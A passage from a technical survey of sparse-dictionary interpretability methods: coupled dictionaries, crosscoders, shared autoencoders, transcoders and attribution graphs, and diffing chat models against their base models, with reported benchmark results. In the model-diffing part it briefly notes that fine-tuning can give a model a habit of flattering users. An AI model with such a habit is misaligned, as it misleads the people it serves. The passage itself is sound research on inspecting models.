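A photograph and its caption have no common timing. Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2013), in *Supervised Coupled Dictionary Learning with Group Structures for Multi-Modal Retrieval*, therefore needed a different tie. They also considered the single code used by Jia and colleagues too restrictive, because a picture may contain a great deal that its text does not mention. Like the semi-coupled method for photographs and sketches, theirs has one code per modality and linear maps between the codes:

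min Σ_m ‖X_m − D_m Z_m‖² + β Σ_m Σ_{n≠m} ‖Z_n − W_m Z_m‖²,

plus penalties on the codes and the maps. What is new is the penalty on the codes, which uses category labels such as "sport" or "geography". For each atom and category, it takes the square root of the sum of the squared weights on all examples in that category. Once an atom is active on one picture of sport, using it on another adds less to the penalty than introducing a new atom would. Pictures in the same category therefore tend to use the same atoms.

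To find the text that matches a picture, the method computes the picture's code, maps it to a text code, predicts a text vector from that, and ranks the real texts by their distance from the prediction. The researchers trained it on 2,173 pairs of pictures and texts from Wikipedia and tested it on 693 others. They also used NUS-WIDE, a collection of tagged pictures. The table gives the percentage of searches in which the true match ranked in the top fifth, so random ranking would score 20%.

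| Method | Wikipedia, picture to text | Wikipedia, text to picture | NUS-WIDE, picture to tags | NUS-WIDE, tags to picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | 22.4 | 23.4 | 39.0 | 40.2 |
| CCA extended with category labels | 28.8 | 25.5 | 42.4 | 29.1 |
| Semi-coupled dictionaries | 37.1 | 27.9 | 44.2 | 32.4 |
| Zhuang and colleagues | 39.0 | 28.4 | 46.4 | 38.8 |

On the Wikipedia dataset, the semi-coupled dictionaries provided most of the improvement over CCA, and the category penalty added two points or less. CCA did best at finding pictures from tags, which Zhuang and colleagues attribute to the close match between the pictures and their hand-picked tags.

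A map from one code to another is enough for prediction, but classification across modalities is easier if both codes lead to the same space. Huang and Wang, in *Coupled Dictionary and Feature Space Learning* (2013), add such a space. They multiply each code by a learned square matrix, giving P_x = U_x Z_x and P_y = U_y Z_y. Requiring only that P_x equal P_y would permit a useless solution in which both matrices are zero. They therefore require each projection to recover the other stream's code, by minimising

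‖Z_x − U_x⁻¹P_y‖² + ‖Z_y − U_y⁻¹P_x‖².

Setting both matrices to the identity, with a very large weight on this term, gives Yang's shared code. Setting only one of them to the identity gives the semi-coupled method.

Huang and Wang trained on 88 sketch-photograph pairs from the collection of student faces that Wang and colleagues had used, then matched sketches to photographs for the other 100 people. Their accuracy averaged 97.4% over five runs, compared with 95.4% for Yang's method, 95.2% for the semi-coupled method and 94.6% for CCA. In a second test, they trained a classifier on actions filmed by one camera and applied it to video from another. The common space gave the best result of four methods for 14 of the 20 camera combinations, even though the paired training videos never included the action being tested.

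### Why a crosscoder needs all its streams

All these methods can compute a code from one stream alone, which a crosscoder's encoder usually cannot do. In the earlier two-layer example, layer A had the activations (3, 2), and removing layer B lowered feature 1's activation from 5 to 1.8. A TopK rule might then discard feature 1. Scaling up the whole code does not help, because feature 2 already receives its full activation of 2 from layer A.

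This is a kind of code mismatch, but layer A, unlike some coarse image patches, contains enough information to determine the right code. A solver that fits A's decoder directions, (0.6, 0) and (0, 1), to the vector (3, 2) finds activations of 5 and 2. The encoder fails because training only used its output as one part of a sum.

Dhimoila and colleagues measured the effect with crosscoders trained on three image-recognition networks, ViT, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Their translation score measures how well a code from one network reconstructs another's activations, and whether operations on dictionary directions carry over. Their consistency score measures whether the same features hold the same information in both networks, for example by applying a classifier trained on one network's features to the other's. Both scores have a maximum of about 1. With the summed code, the crosscoder scored 0.596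 for translation and 0.794 for consistency. With each encoder alone, the scores fell to 0.319 and 0.000. Parts of the consistency score count as zero when the basic classifier fails, so codes that score 0.000 may still have something in common.

The score of 0.596 also overstates how well translation works, because the summed code includes information from the network it is supposed to predict.

### Encoders that work one at a time

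*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) replaces the summed code with a code from a single network. For each training batch, the method picks one network at random, encodes its activations and decodes the code into the activations of every network:

z = encoder_i(x_i) and x̂_j = D_j z for every j.

This method combines an SAE for network i with something like a transcoder from i to each of the other networks. The encoder receives the same information in training as in use, so the crosscoder's code mismatch does not arise.

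SPARC, by Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues (2026), gives each network its own code but uses all the codes to choose one shared set of active features. It adds the codes together and finds the k largest entries of the sum. Each network then keeps its own values for those k features and sets the others to zero. Monaci and colleagues likewise used the same active atoms for sound and video, with separate weights for each. SPARC's training also requires each code to reconstruct the other networks' activations.

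Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) adapt this design in *SharedSAE* to work with one model at a time. They trained on Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, using language models of about a billion parameters each. These models divide text into tokens differently, so the method first finds stretches of text where their token boundaries coincide. If one model splits "unhappy" into "un" and "happy" while another has a single token for it, the method pairs the activations at the end of the word.

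With a_m as the code of model m before selection, the active features are

- the k largest entries of Σ_m a_m/‖a_m‖, for half of the training steps, or
- the k largest entries of a single randomly chosen a_m, for the other half.

Dividing by ‖a_m‖ prevents a model with large activations from dominating the selection of features, but each model's decoder still receives the original values. The second rule prepares each encoder to be used without the others. Masking one layer's input in the fmxcoder has the same purpose, but the second rule excludes the other models only from the selection of features. As in SPARC, each model's code must also reconstruct the other models' activations, after a correction for differences in size.

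The table below includes a separate SAE for each model as a reference. Variance explained measures reconstruction quality. The last column measures next-token prediction when the reconstruction replaces the real activations. A score of 1 means the replacement does no damage, and 0 means it does as much damage as substituting the average activation. The column without Gemma was recalculated from the results for the individual models.

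| Method | Variance explained, four models | Without Gemma | Prediction preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate SAEs | 0.831 | 0.819 | 0.963 |
| SharedSAE, one model selects | 0.803 | 0.798 | 0.957 |
| Universal SAE | 0.760 | 0.751 | 0.925 |
| SPARC, all models select | 0.732 | 0.766 | – |
| SPARC, one model selects | 0.613 | 0.734 | 0.770 |
| Crosscoder | 0.574 | 0.687 | 0.882 |

SharedSAE kept 96.6% of the variance that separate SAEs explained. The low averages for SPARC and the crosscoder come largely from Gemma, where SPARC explained 25% of the variance (with Gemma selecting alone) and the crosscoder explained 23%. The methods differ much less on the other three models, though SharedSAE still leads. SPARC's scores also benefit from using the true size of each activation vector. With one fixed scale per model, which is what a user would have, its averages fall to 0.643 and 0.490.

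Features can reconstruct activations well without meaning the same thing in every model, so Ognev and colleagues measured how strongly each feature's activations correlated between models on the same text. SPARC had the highest correlations when all the models selected features together, and SharedSAE had the highest when each model selected its own. The test with separate selection is more informative, because joint selection makes features active together. SharedSAE's correlations were 1.8 times as high as those obtained by training separate SAEs and pairing their most similar features afterwards.

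With a shared list of features, researchers could describe each feature once and reuse the description. Descriptions shared across all four models scored about as well as descriptions of features from separate SAEs, but this comparison covers only features whose descriptions had already passed a clarity test.

Researchers can also add a new model without retraining the rest. They freeze the existing encoders and decoders and train a new encoder and decoder on the features that the original models select. Ognev and colleagues report reconstruction close to that of a dedicated SAE, including for fine-tuned models and models with a different architecture. The procedure resembles Zeyde's two-step fit, but it also learns an encoder so that the new model can eventually produce its own codes.

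### Translation without agreement

The framework of Dhimoila and colleagues distinguishes two goals that these methods tend to combine. With encoder E_i and decoder D_i for network i, and x_i and x_j as the two networks' activations on the same input, the goals are:

- translation: D_j(E_i(x_i)) = x_j
- concept consistency: E_i(x_i) = E_j(x_j)

If both autoencoders reconstruct perfectly, consistency implies translation, because E_i(x_i) then equals E_j(x_j), the code from which D_j reconstructs x_j. Translation implies consistency only if no two codes in use decode to the same vector, which an overcomplete dictionary cannot guarantee.

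A Universal SAE can fail in this way. Suppose that early in training one network's encoder represents dogs with feature 12 and another's with feature 40. Both decoders can learn to reconstruct dogs from either feature. Every reconstruction and translation is then correct, although the two networks never use the same feature for dogs. Changing either encoder alone would at first make the results worse, so training can get stuck there. Training favors merging the two features more strongly in a crosscoder with a limit on active features, because using both takes up two places in its single code. Each encoder of a Universal SAE has its own limit, so the split takes up no extra place in either code.

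For purely linear encoders and decoders, with no sparsity, the consistency goal leads back to CCA. Let X and Y contain the centred activations on n inputs, with codes XW_x and YW_y of K entries each. Making the codes agree means minimising (1/n)‖XW_x − YW_y‖². Zero matrices achieve this trivially, which is the useless solution that Huang and Wang had to exclude. Here the remedy is whitening, which requires the entries of each code to have variance 1 and no correlation with one another. The expression then becomes

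2K − 2(r₁ + … + r_K),

where r_k is the correlation between entry k of one code and entry k of the other. The codes agree best when these correlations are as high as possible, and finding the directions that maximise them is CCA.

Dhimoila and colleagues also derive CCA from translation combined with reconstruction, and conclude that the two goals coincide in the linear case. Their proof treats the reconstruction error as constant once the codes are white. This is true if the activations are also white, but not in general. Suppose an activation vector has two uncorrelated coordinates with variances 4 and 1, and the code has one entry of variance 1. Storing the first coordinate leaves an error of 1, while storing the second leaves an error of 4. Minimising reconstruction error therefore means storing the first coordinate, even if only the second has a counterpart in the other network.

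In the experiments on image networks with sparse codes, doing well on one of the two goals did not necessarily mean doing well on the other. Each row of the table shows the results of adding one or two terms to ordinary SAE training, and the first score measures how well the features describe their own network.

| Added to reconstruction | Own network | Translation | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
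| Nothing | 0.913 | 0.018 | 0.000 |
| Translation | 0.902 | 0.728 | 0.217 |
| Consistency | 0.576 | 0.055 | 0.602 |
| Both | 0.836 | 0.733 | 0.619 |
| Cycle | 0.918 | 0.072 | 0.000 |

Training for one goal did little to improve the other. Training only for consistency also made the description of each network worse, perhaps because encoders can match their outputs more easily by leaving out information that only one network has.

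The cycle term requires a vector to return to its starting point after translation to the other network and back. It needs no paired examples, so researchers have used the same idea to translate between languages and between kinds of images. But wrong translations can also satisfy the cycle term, for example if the method translates "cat" as "dog" and "dog" back as "cat".

### How few pairs are enough

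Another way to avoid pairs is to compare the distribution of each feature's activations in the two networks, that is, how often and how strongly it is active, without checking whether it is active on the same inputs. If cats and dogs appear equally often and activate their features equally strongly, swapping the two features again makes no difference. On real activations, distribution terms for both goals scored only 0.012 for translation and 0.000 for consistency. They had worked in a synthetic test, which Dhimoila and colleagues suspect was too simple.

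A few pairs can rule out such swaps. The Coupled SAE has a separate encoder and decoder for each network. It applies distribution terms to all the data and adds the translation and consistency terms for the available pairs. The researchers had about 1.2 million images and kept only one pair in 1,000, or about 1,200 pairs.

| Method | Own network | Translation | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder, summed code | 0.887 | 0.596 | 0.794 |
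| Crosscoder, single encoders | 0.860 | 0.319 | 0.000 |
| Universal SAE | 0.895 | 0.731 | 0.435 |
| Coupled SAE, 0.1% of pairs | 0.893 | 0.738 | 0.795 |

The Coupled SAE is as consistent as the crosscoder but doesn't need every network at once. It is more consistent than the Universal SAE, but their translation scores are almost the same. The Coupled SAE's translation score is 0.738 in the main results and 0.732 in the detailed results.

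The consistency score is higher than the 0.619 obtained with all pairs and no distribution terms. The two versions differ in their loss as well as their share of pairs, so this comparison doesn't show that fewer pairs are better. With the distribution terms included, reducing the share of pairs made little difference. The pattern was similar for the image and text halves of CLIP-type models, which are trained to match pictures with captions. Using 0.1% of the pairs gave 0.505 for translation and 0.554 for consistency, compared with 0.277 and 0.345 using all pairs but no distribution terms.

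The unpaired data in these experiments were easier than most real unpaired data. Dhimoila and colleagues made them by shuffling paired data, so both networks still processed the same images and the true distributions matched exactly. Photographs and texts from unrelated collections might cover different subjects, and forcing their features to be equally common could then create false matches. The experiments do not show how many pairs such data would need.

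*Learning Coupled Dictionaries from Unpaired Data for Image Super-Resolution* applies a form of anchoring to images. It uses sharp photographs and noisy coarse ones that show different scenes, but it also shrinks each sharp photograph to make a clean coarse copy. Each sharp patch and its coarse copy must use entries with the same number in two dictionaries of 4,096 entries each. Real coarse patches use the same coarse dictionary, with 32 variations of every entry to account for noise and compression. To sharpen a patch, the method finds the nearest coarse entry and looks up the sharp entry with the same number.

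This code has only one content entry per patch, unlike a sparse sum. The training images are unpaired, but the dictionaries depend on pairs that the method creates. Noise can also lead the method to choose the wrong coarse entry, which makes the sharp entry wrong too. On one benchmark at fourfold magnification, the method scored 0.259 on a measure of visible difference from the true image, where lower is better. The best earlier unpaired method in the comparison scored 0.321, and a much larger network trained on artificial pairs scored 0.238. *Dictionary-Based Deblurring for Unpaired Data* (2025) tests coupled dictionaries with full, partial and no pairing, and reports better results than conventional coupled dictionaries in all three settings.

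No simple operation, like shrinking an image, turns Llama's activations into Qwen's. But paired activations are easy to get for language models, because researchers can run the models on the same text and align the tokens, as Ognev and colleagues did with four models. Anchoring with only a few pairs is more useful across modalities such as images and text, where someone has to find or write a description to match each image.

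## Building circuits from transcoders

A circuit is the part of a network's computation that produces a particular behaviour. With sparse dictionaries, researchers can draw it as a graph whose nodes are features. Each arrow from feature i to feature j is labelled with the amount that i contributes to the activation of j. Ideally, the graph shows how a language model gets from a prompt to its answer.

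### From one feature to the next

SAE features can serve as the nodes of a circuit, but the MLPs between them complicate the connections. For example, a neuron might compute ReLU(f + g − 1), where f and g are the activations of two features before the MLP. Raising f from 0 to 1 leaves the neuron at 0 if g is 0, but raises it from 0 to 1 if g is 1. The connection from f to the neuron therefore has no fixed strength, and an SAE feature after the MLP usually depends on many neurons.

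Researchers can still measure the link between two features on one text, but the result may not hold for others. In an example from Dunefsky and colleagues, a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature. A measurement on one text does not show whether English surnames would activate the later feature too.

Transcoders remove this obstacle because they replace the MLP's computation instead of describing the vectors on either side of it. A transcoder feature with activation z_i and decoder direction d_i adds the vector z_i d_i to the residual stream. A later MLP receives this vector as part of a sum, and feature j in that MLP's transcoder takes the dot product of the sum with its encoder direction w_j. The contribution of i to j is therefore

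z_i × (d_i · w_j).

If feature i has an activation of 2 and the dot product is 0.5, the contribution to feature j is 1. If all other contributions add up to 0.7 and feature j has a bias of −0.4, feature j's activation is 1 + 0.7 − 0.4 = 1.3.

Only the activation depends on the text. If feature i has an activation of 4, the contribution is 2, but the dot product is still 0.5. Researchers can compute the dot products from the weights alone and list everything that could activate feature j, which answers the question about English surnames. They can also replace d_i with each token's initial vector. For one feature in GPT-2 Small's first MLP, the highest-scoring tokens were fragments such as "kowski" and "chenko", mostly from Polish surnames.

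However, a large dot product does not prove that a link matters. Millions of features share the residual stream, so some pairs have large dot products even though they are never active together. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) calls this interference and reports that it makes many of the strongest links hard to interpret. Weighting each link by how strongly its two features are active together brings out more meaningful links. But it also hides inhibition, because a feature that reliably suppresses another is rarely active at the same time as it.

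Links can also run from one token to another through attention heads. A head multiplies the vector at the earlier token by a fixed matrix and by an attention score, which depends on the text. Dunefsky and colleagues take the scores as given, so their links show what information a head moves but not why it attends to the earlier token.

Results are mixed on whether transcoders are less accurate than SAEs. *DifFRACT* (2026) compares the two on the image generator FLUX.1[schnell]. In all six settings, the transcoders were as accurate as the SAEs or modestly better at the same sparsity.

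### Identifying a feature without reading the text

Dunefsky and colleagues tested whether these links contain enough information to identify an unknown feature. They chose a random feature from a transcoder in GPT-2 Small and found a text on which it was strongly active, but did not read the text. They computed how much each earlier feature contributed to the chosen feature, kept the features that contributed most, and repeated this for each of those.

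The unknown feature was active at token 37. These were the main contributions:

| Position | What the contributing features respond to |
|---|---|
| Token 37 | Semicolons |
| Token 36 | Years such as 1973 and 1967 |
| Token 35 | Surnames |
| Token 31 | An opening bracket |

The researchers guessed that the feature responds to semicolons in academic citations. They then looked at the texts that activated it most, which included the example they had analysed, "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

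This is a better test than explaining a feature whose meaning is already known, because the guess could have been wrong. But the task was fairly easy, because first-layer features mostly stand for single tokens and so almost reveal the text. In six other studies, the researchers therefore also did not allow themselves to use first-layer feature activations. They checked the semicolon explanation against texts and confirmed that they had identified the feature correctly, but this does not show that GPT-2 itself combines the bracket, surname and year in the way the transcoders do.

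### A graph for a whole answer

Like separate SAEs, per-layer transcoders learn a lasting feature again in each layer, which makes the chains of links long. The cross-layer transcoder, or CLT, shortens them by giving each feature several decoders, as in a crosscoder. A feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With u_l as the residual stream at layer l and v_m as the MLP output at layer m,

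z_l = JumpReLU(W_l u_l) and v̂_m = D₁→m z₁ + D₂→m z₂ + … + D_m→m z_m.

The link between two CLT features is still the first feature's activation times a dot product, but the dot product now uses the sum of all the first feature's decoders that write to layers before the second feature's layer.

Lindsey and colleagues described early experiments with CLTs in their 2024 crosscoder note. Ameisen and colleagues later trained CLTs with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer language model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The 18-layer model has MLPs in 17 of its layers, so its CLT has 17 encoder matrices but 153 decoder matrices.

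A replacement model uses the CLT's outputs in place of all the MLPs and runs the attention modules as usual. Errors accumulate because each layer receives the imperfect results of the layers before it. For the 18-layer model, the largest CLT had an average reconstruction error of about 11.5%, with 88 active features per token. Its replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The researchers chose fairly difficult prompts, on which the original model predicted the correct token with less than 80% confidence. The largest CLT for Haiku had an error of 21.7%, with 235 active features per token.

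*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports much higher agreement, 98.7%, for a replacement of a 0.6-billion-parameter model. That figure comes from the prompts in the study's own tasks, so it does not show that the paper's transcoders are better.

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt and fix the attention scores and normalisation factors at their values from that run. They also add the CLT's reconstruction error to each reconstructed MLP output. The local replacement model then matches the original model's output exactly, and each feature's input equals the sum of its incoming links.

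This exact match is not evidence that the CLT is good. A CLT that always produced zeros would match just as well, because the corrections would supply the entire output.

An attribution graph shows the links in the local replacement model. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the possible output tokens and error nodes, which represent the corrections. Error nodes have outgoing links but no incoming ones, because the CLT does not explain them. A short prompt can produce millions of links, so the researchers keep only the nodes and links that most influence the output. This typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes while reducing the explained share of the behaviour by only 20%. They then group similar features by hand.

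The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that the graph traces all the way back to the prompt. Suppose an output gets 70% of its input from one feature and 30% from an error node. If the feature gets 80% of its own input from a token and the rest from another error node, the score is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, a CLT graph scored 0.61 and a per-layer transcoder graph scored 0.37. In another, the average path from the prompt to the output had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders.

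Computing a graph is quick. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses per-layer transcoders, reports times from a few seconds for the smallest Qwen-3 model it studied to a minute or two for one with 14 billion parameters. Interpreting the graph takes much longer, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that this work must be repeated for every prompt. The method has nevertheless spread beyond its inventors. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, hosts replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind.

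### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model correctly answered Austin. It might have worked out the state first or memorised a connection between Dallas and Austin.

In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote the answer Austin. The graph also showed a more direct path from Dallas to Austin.

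The researchers tested the graph by changing the activations of feature groups in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and the model answered with other state capitals. When the researchers suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave answers that were not capitals.

They also took features for California from a similar prompt about Oakland. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model output Sacramento. If the answer had depended only on a memorised connection between Dallas and Austin, replacing the state features should not have had this effect.

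These interventions were stronger than removing a feature, because the researchers set activations to negative multiples of their original values. Some of the agreement with the graph was automatic. The method fixes MLP outputs at chosen values up to a certain layer, so features before that layer must respond as the graph predicts. The researchers therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answer, which the procedure does not guarantee.

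The Dallas example is one of the successes. Lindsey and colleagues found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A common problem is that the graphs don't explain attention. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the graph traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it. When a prompt requested malware with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

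Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs more systematically by comparing a feature's influence on later features, according to the graph, with the effect of removing it from the original model. The rank correlation was 0.72. They then made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, but agreement became much worse over many layers. A graph's short links are therefore more trustworthy than its long chains.

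### When a graph is too simple

The shorter paths in CLT graphs are convenient, but the original model may use the longer ones. Lindsey and colleagues warned in their crosscoder note that the causal description would probably differ from the model's own. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model has to complete an analogy between capitals and countries. With per-layer transcoders, the graph contains a path through seven Copenhagen features, and features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforce one another. The CLT graph moves all the Copenhagen features to layer 1, so the interaction disappears.

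Merging features is reasonable if several layers build up the same feature in parallel, but misleading if a later layer uses the result of an earlier one. For example, if one MLP turns "Copenhagen" into "Denmark" and a later MLP turns "Denmark" into "Danish", a CLT can reproduce both outputs with a single Copenhagen feature that has a decoder for each. Its graph shows no link from Denmark to Danish, even though suppressing Denmark in the original model would prevent Danish from appearing.

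The penalty used to train the CLT encourages this. For a feature with activation z and decoders of total length r, it is proportional to tanh(crz), where c is a constant. The total length is that of all the decoders stacked into one vector, and tanh is a function that levels off at 1. With c = z = 1, the two ways of representing Copenhagen, Denmark and Danish cost:

| Representation | Penalty |
|---|---|
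| Two features with one decoder of length 1 each | 0.76 + 0.76 = 1.52 |
| One feature with two decoders of length 1 | tanh(1.41) = 0.89 |

Adding up the decoder lengths separately, as the crosscoder penalty does, would raise the second penalty only to tanh(2) = 0.96, so the levelling-off of tanh is enough on its own to favour the shortcut.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a small network with a known algorithm. A CLT reproduced the network's behaviour but replaced a multi-step computation with a sum of single steps. The paper also presents preliminary evidence from real language models, where CLTs and per-layer transcoders sometimes suggested very different explanations of the same behaviour. The true algorithm is unknown in these models, so the disagreement does not show which explanation is wrong.

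Accuracy may not decide between the two designs either. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that they performed very similarly as replacements for MLPs in an image-recognition network. Both worked well in late layers but deteriorated when they replaced all layers for all parts of the image.

### Can a transcoder invent a mechanism?

Transcoders for a single layer can misdescribe a network too. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained them on a network that computes the absolute value of each input number, using one neuron for positive values and another for negative ones. On varied inputs, the transcoder recovered these neurons. When a single input, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere, made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder developed a feature for that input, although the network has no special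 mechanism for it. The feature developed because using one active feature instead of three lowers the sparsity penalty.

The two mechanisms give the same output on the repeated input but respond differently to small changes. If the first number rises from 1 to 1.1, only the first output of the network changes, whereas all three outputs change in a transcoder that relies on the memorised feature. This difference shows up in the Jacobian, a matrix that lists how strongly each output responds to each input. Adding a penalty on the mismatch between the two Jacobians removed the memorised feature. Olah describes the work as very preliminary, and doubts that a perfect match is desirable in real models because superposition would add interference to their Jacobians.

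*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compared the Jacobians of MLPs and their transcoders in real language models. In Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was only about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. Nearly all of this similarity came from features whose encoder and decoder directions closely matched those of a single neuron. These "neuron features" scored about 0.3 on their own, while all the other features together scored about 0.05.

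Neuron features were also more stable. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting point. When each transcoder had a million features, only about 22,000 appeared in both, and almost half of those were neuron features.

In two cross-layer transcoders, the more a feature relied on its decoders for later layers, the less it resembled any neuron (correlations from −0.59 to −0.93). Shabalin and Piotrowski take this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer links do not reflect the original computation. That seems too strong, because a feature that several MLPs compute together would also not resemble any single neuron. The low Jacobian similarity is stronger evidence, but it comes from per-layer transcoders.

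If much of what transcoders get right comes from neurons, researchers might build graphs from neurons directly. When Ameisen and colleagues kept only strong activations, neurons did worse than both kinds of transcoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski confirmed this for Gemma 3 4B, but then trained a linear map to correct the neurons' combined output. With this correction, neurons kept the model's predictions closer to the original's than transcoders did, but still reconstructed the MLP output less accurately.

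Transcoders remain better than neurons at isolating specific concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched for transcoder features and neurons that respond to 1,500 two-word phrases. In the text that most activated each selected transcoder feature, the feature was active on the intended phrase in 75.6% of cases, compared with almost none for the selected neurons. Dunefsky and colleagues found a similar advantage when GPT-2 Small had to complete a sentence about a war that began in 1737 by supplying a later year. Recovering most of the model's performance took a handful of transcoder features but many more neurons.

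Changing how training starts may combine some of the advantages. When Shabalin and Piotrowski initialized the encoder with neuron directions, the share of features with an encoder similarity above 0.5 to some neuron rose from 11% to 92%, and training reached the same loss faster. But similarity to a neuron does not guarantee that a feature's links are correct, so researchers still need to test a graph by intervening in the original model.

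### Earlier ways of linking codes

The matrix M in Wang and colleagues' semi-coupled dictionaries also links codes. If a coarse atom has a weight of 2 and the corresponding entry of M is 0.5, the atom contributes 1 to the predicted weight of a sharp atom. A link between transcoder features uses the same arithmetic, multiplying a fixed number (here, the entry of M) by one that depends on the input (here, the coarse atom's weight).

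The map M does not have to explain an existing computation, so if two different maps produce equally good images, either can be used. Two transcoders that produce equally good outputs, however, may lead to conflicting explanations of a network, and at most one can be right about any step where they disagree. M also can't be tested by intervening on something outside the dictionary model, since changing a coarse weight only shows how M works.

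Multi-layer convolutional sparse coding is a closer precedent because it has a whole sequence of linked codes. Papyan, Romano and Elad (2016), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Analyzed via Convolutional Sparse Coding*, start with an image X that is a sparse sum of small local patterns. They then assume that the code for these patterns is itself a sparse sum of larger combinations:

X = D₁Z₁, Z₁ = D₂Z₂, and so on.

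Each code in the middle is thus both a description of the level below and a signal for the level above to describe, as *Multi-Layer Sparse Coding* (2018) points out. A simple way to find the codes is to compute

Z₁ ≈ ReLU(D₁ᵀX − β₁) and Z₂ ≈ ReLU(D₂ᵀZ₁ − β₂),

where β₁ and β₂ are thresholds. Papyan and colleagues show that this is the forward pass of a convolutional neural network, apart from the network's freedom to use a different threshold for each entry. An entry of Z₁ contributes to an entry of Z₂ by its activation times a fixed entry of D₂, so every link again has one part that depends on the input and one that does not.

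The theory also includes a proof that the codes are unique if they are sparse enough, which attribution graphs lack. For a single layer, the number of active atoms that can affect any one image patch must be below ½(1 + 1/μ), where μ is the largest overlap between two atoms. With μ = 0.1, the limit is five atoms. Papyan and colleagues extend such guarantees to several layers, but these guarantees depend on the assumption that images have this layered structure.

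This work explains how a neural network's forward pass can recover the codes of an image. It does not explain why a particular trained network gave a particular answer. It also has no separate replacement model, because the codes are the network's own activations and the dictionaries are its own filters. A graph of neurons, of the kind Shabalin and Piotrowski favour, is closer to this than a graph of transcoder features. But unlike Lindsey and colleagues, who suppressed the Texas features in Haiku, Papyan and colleagues do not suppress an entry of a code to test whether the network's answer depends on it.

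## Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

A base model has learned only to continue text. Companies turn it into a chatbot by fine-tuning, a second, much shorter round of training, for instance on conversations. Fine-tuning can also introduce faults, such as a habit of flattering users. Because fine-tuning takes far less computation than the first round, it probably changes only part of the network, so finding those changes may be easier than understanding the whole model. Researchers call this search model diffing, after the "diff" that lists the edits to software. Lindsey and colleagues trace the idea to a team at OpenAI in 2018, which hoped to check a new model for safety by reviewing only what had changed since the previous one.

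With a crosscoder, the procedure has five steps:

1. Run both models on the same text and record their activations, usually at a middle layer.
2. Train one crosscoder on the paired activations.
3. Compare the lengths of each feature's two decoder directions.
4. Read the texts that most activate the features with a substantial decoder in only one model.
5. Add or remove these features while a model is running, and see whether its behaviour changes.

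For the third step, Minder and colleagues give each feature the score

½ (1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖)).

The relative decoder norm difference is 0 if only the base model has a decoder for the feature, ½ if the two decoders are equally long, and 1 if only the chat model has one. Features count as "chat-only" at 0.9 or above, where the base decoder is at most a fifth as long as the chat decoder. Features between 0.4 and 0.6 count as shared.

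### Claude 3 Sonnet and its base

Lindsey and colleagues made the first comparison of this kind by training a crosscoder with one million features on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. Each model had between 4,000 and 5,000 exclusive features, which together made up about 1% of the dictionary.

Several features exclusive to the base model made immediate sense because they represented conversations in which an assistant behaves in ways that Claude's training discourages. But the researchers had picked these examples by hand, and they could not readily interpret most of the exclusive features. They had more success starting from particular words of interest and looking at which features were active on those words.

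Lindsey and colleagues also compared the decoder directions of the shared features. Nearly all pointed the same way in both models, but for a few thousand the correlation was very low or negative. They suspect the fine-tuned model uses these concepts in a new way, but did not investigate further. Sorting features by decoder length alone would miss such changes, because a feature counts as shared if its two decoders are equally long, whatever their directions.

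The many obscure exclusive features were a bigger problem for the method. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues later attributed part of this problem to competition for space in the dictionary. Minder and colleagues looked into the simpler possibility that many of these features are not exclusive.

### How a shared concept can look exclusive

They describe two ways an L1 crosscoder can go wrong. In one, Complete Shrinkage, the penalty on separate decoder lengths sets a weak base decoder to zero, as in the earlier example of false exclusivity, and the concept ends up in the reconstruction error.

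In the other, Latent Decoupling, the crosscoder does reconstruct the concept in the base model, but with different features. Suppose that both models represent refusals along the same direction and differ only in when they use it. On text 1 it is active in both models, on text 2 only in the chat model, and on text 3 only in the base model. With activations and decoder lengths of 1, there are two ways to describe this:

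| Features in the dictionary | Penalty on texts 1, 2 and 3 | Active features on texts 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| One shared, one chat-only, one base-only | 2, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| One chat-only, one base-only | 2, 1, 1 | 2, 1, 1 |

The L1 penalty is the same with or without the shared feature, so it does not favor learning that feature, and leaving it out frees a place in the dictionary. The remaining chat-only feature then suggests that the base model has no concept of refusal, when both models use that concept on text 1.

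BatchTopK should help with both problems. It has no term that pushes a weak decoder to zero. It also limits the number of active features, so it favours the three-feature description, which needs only one active feature on text 1.

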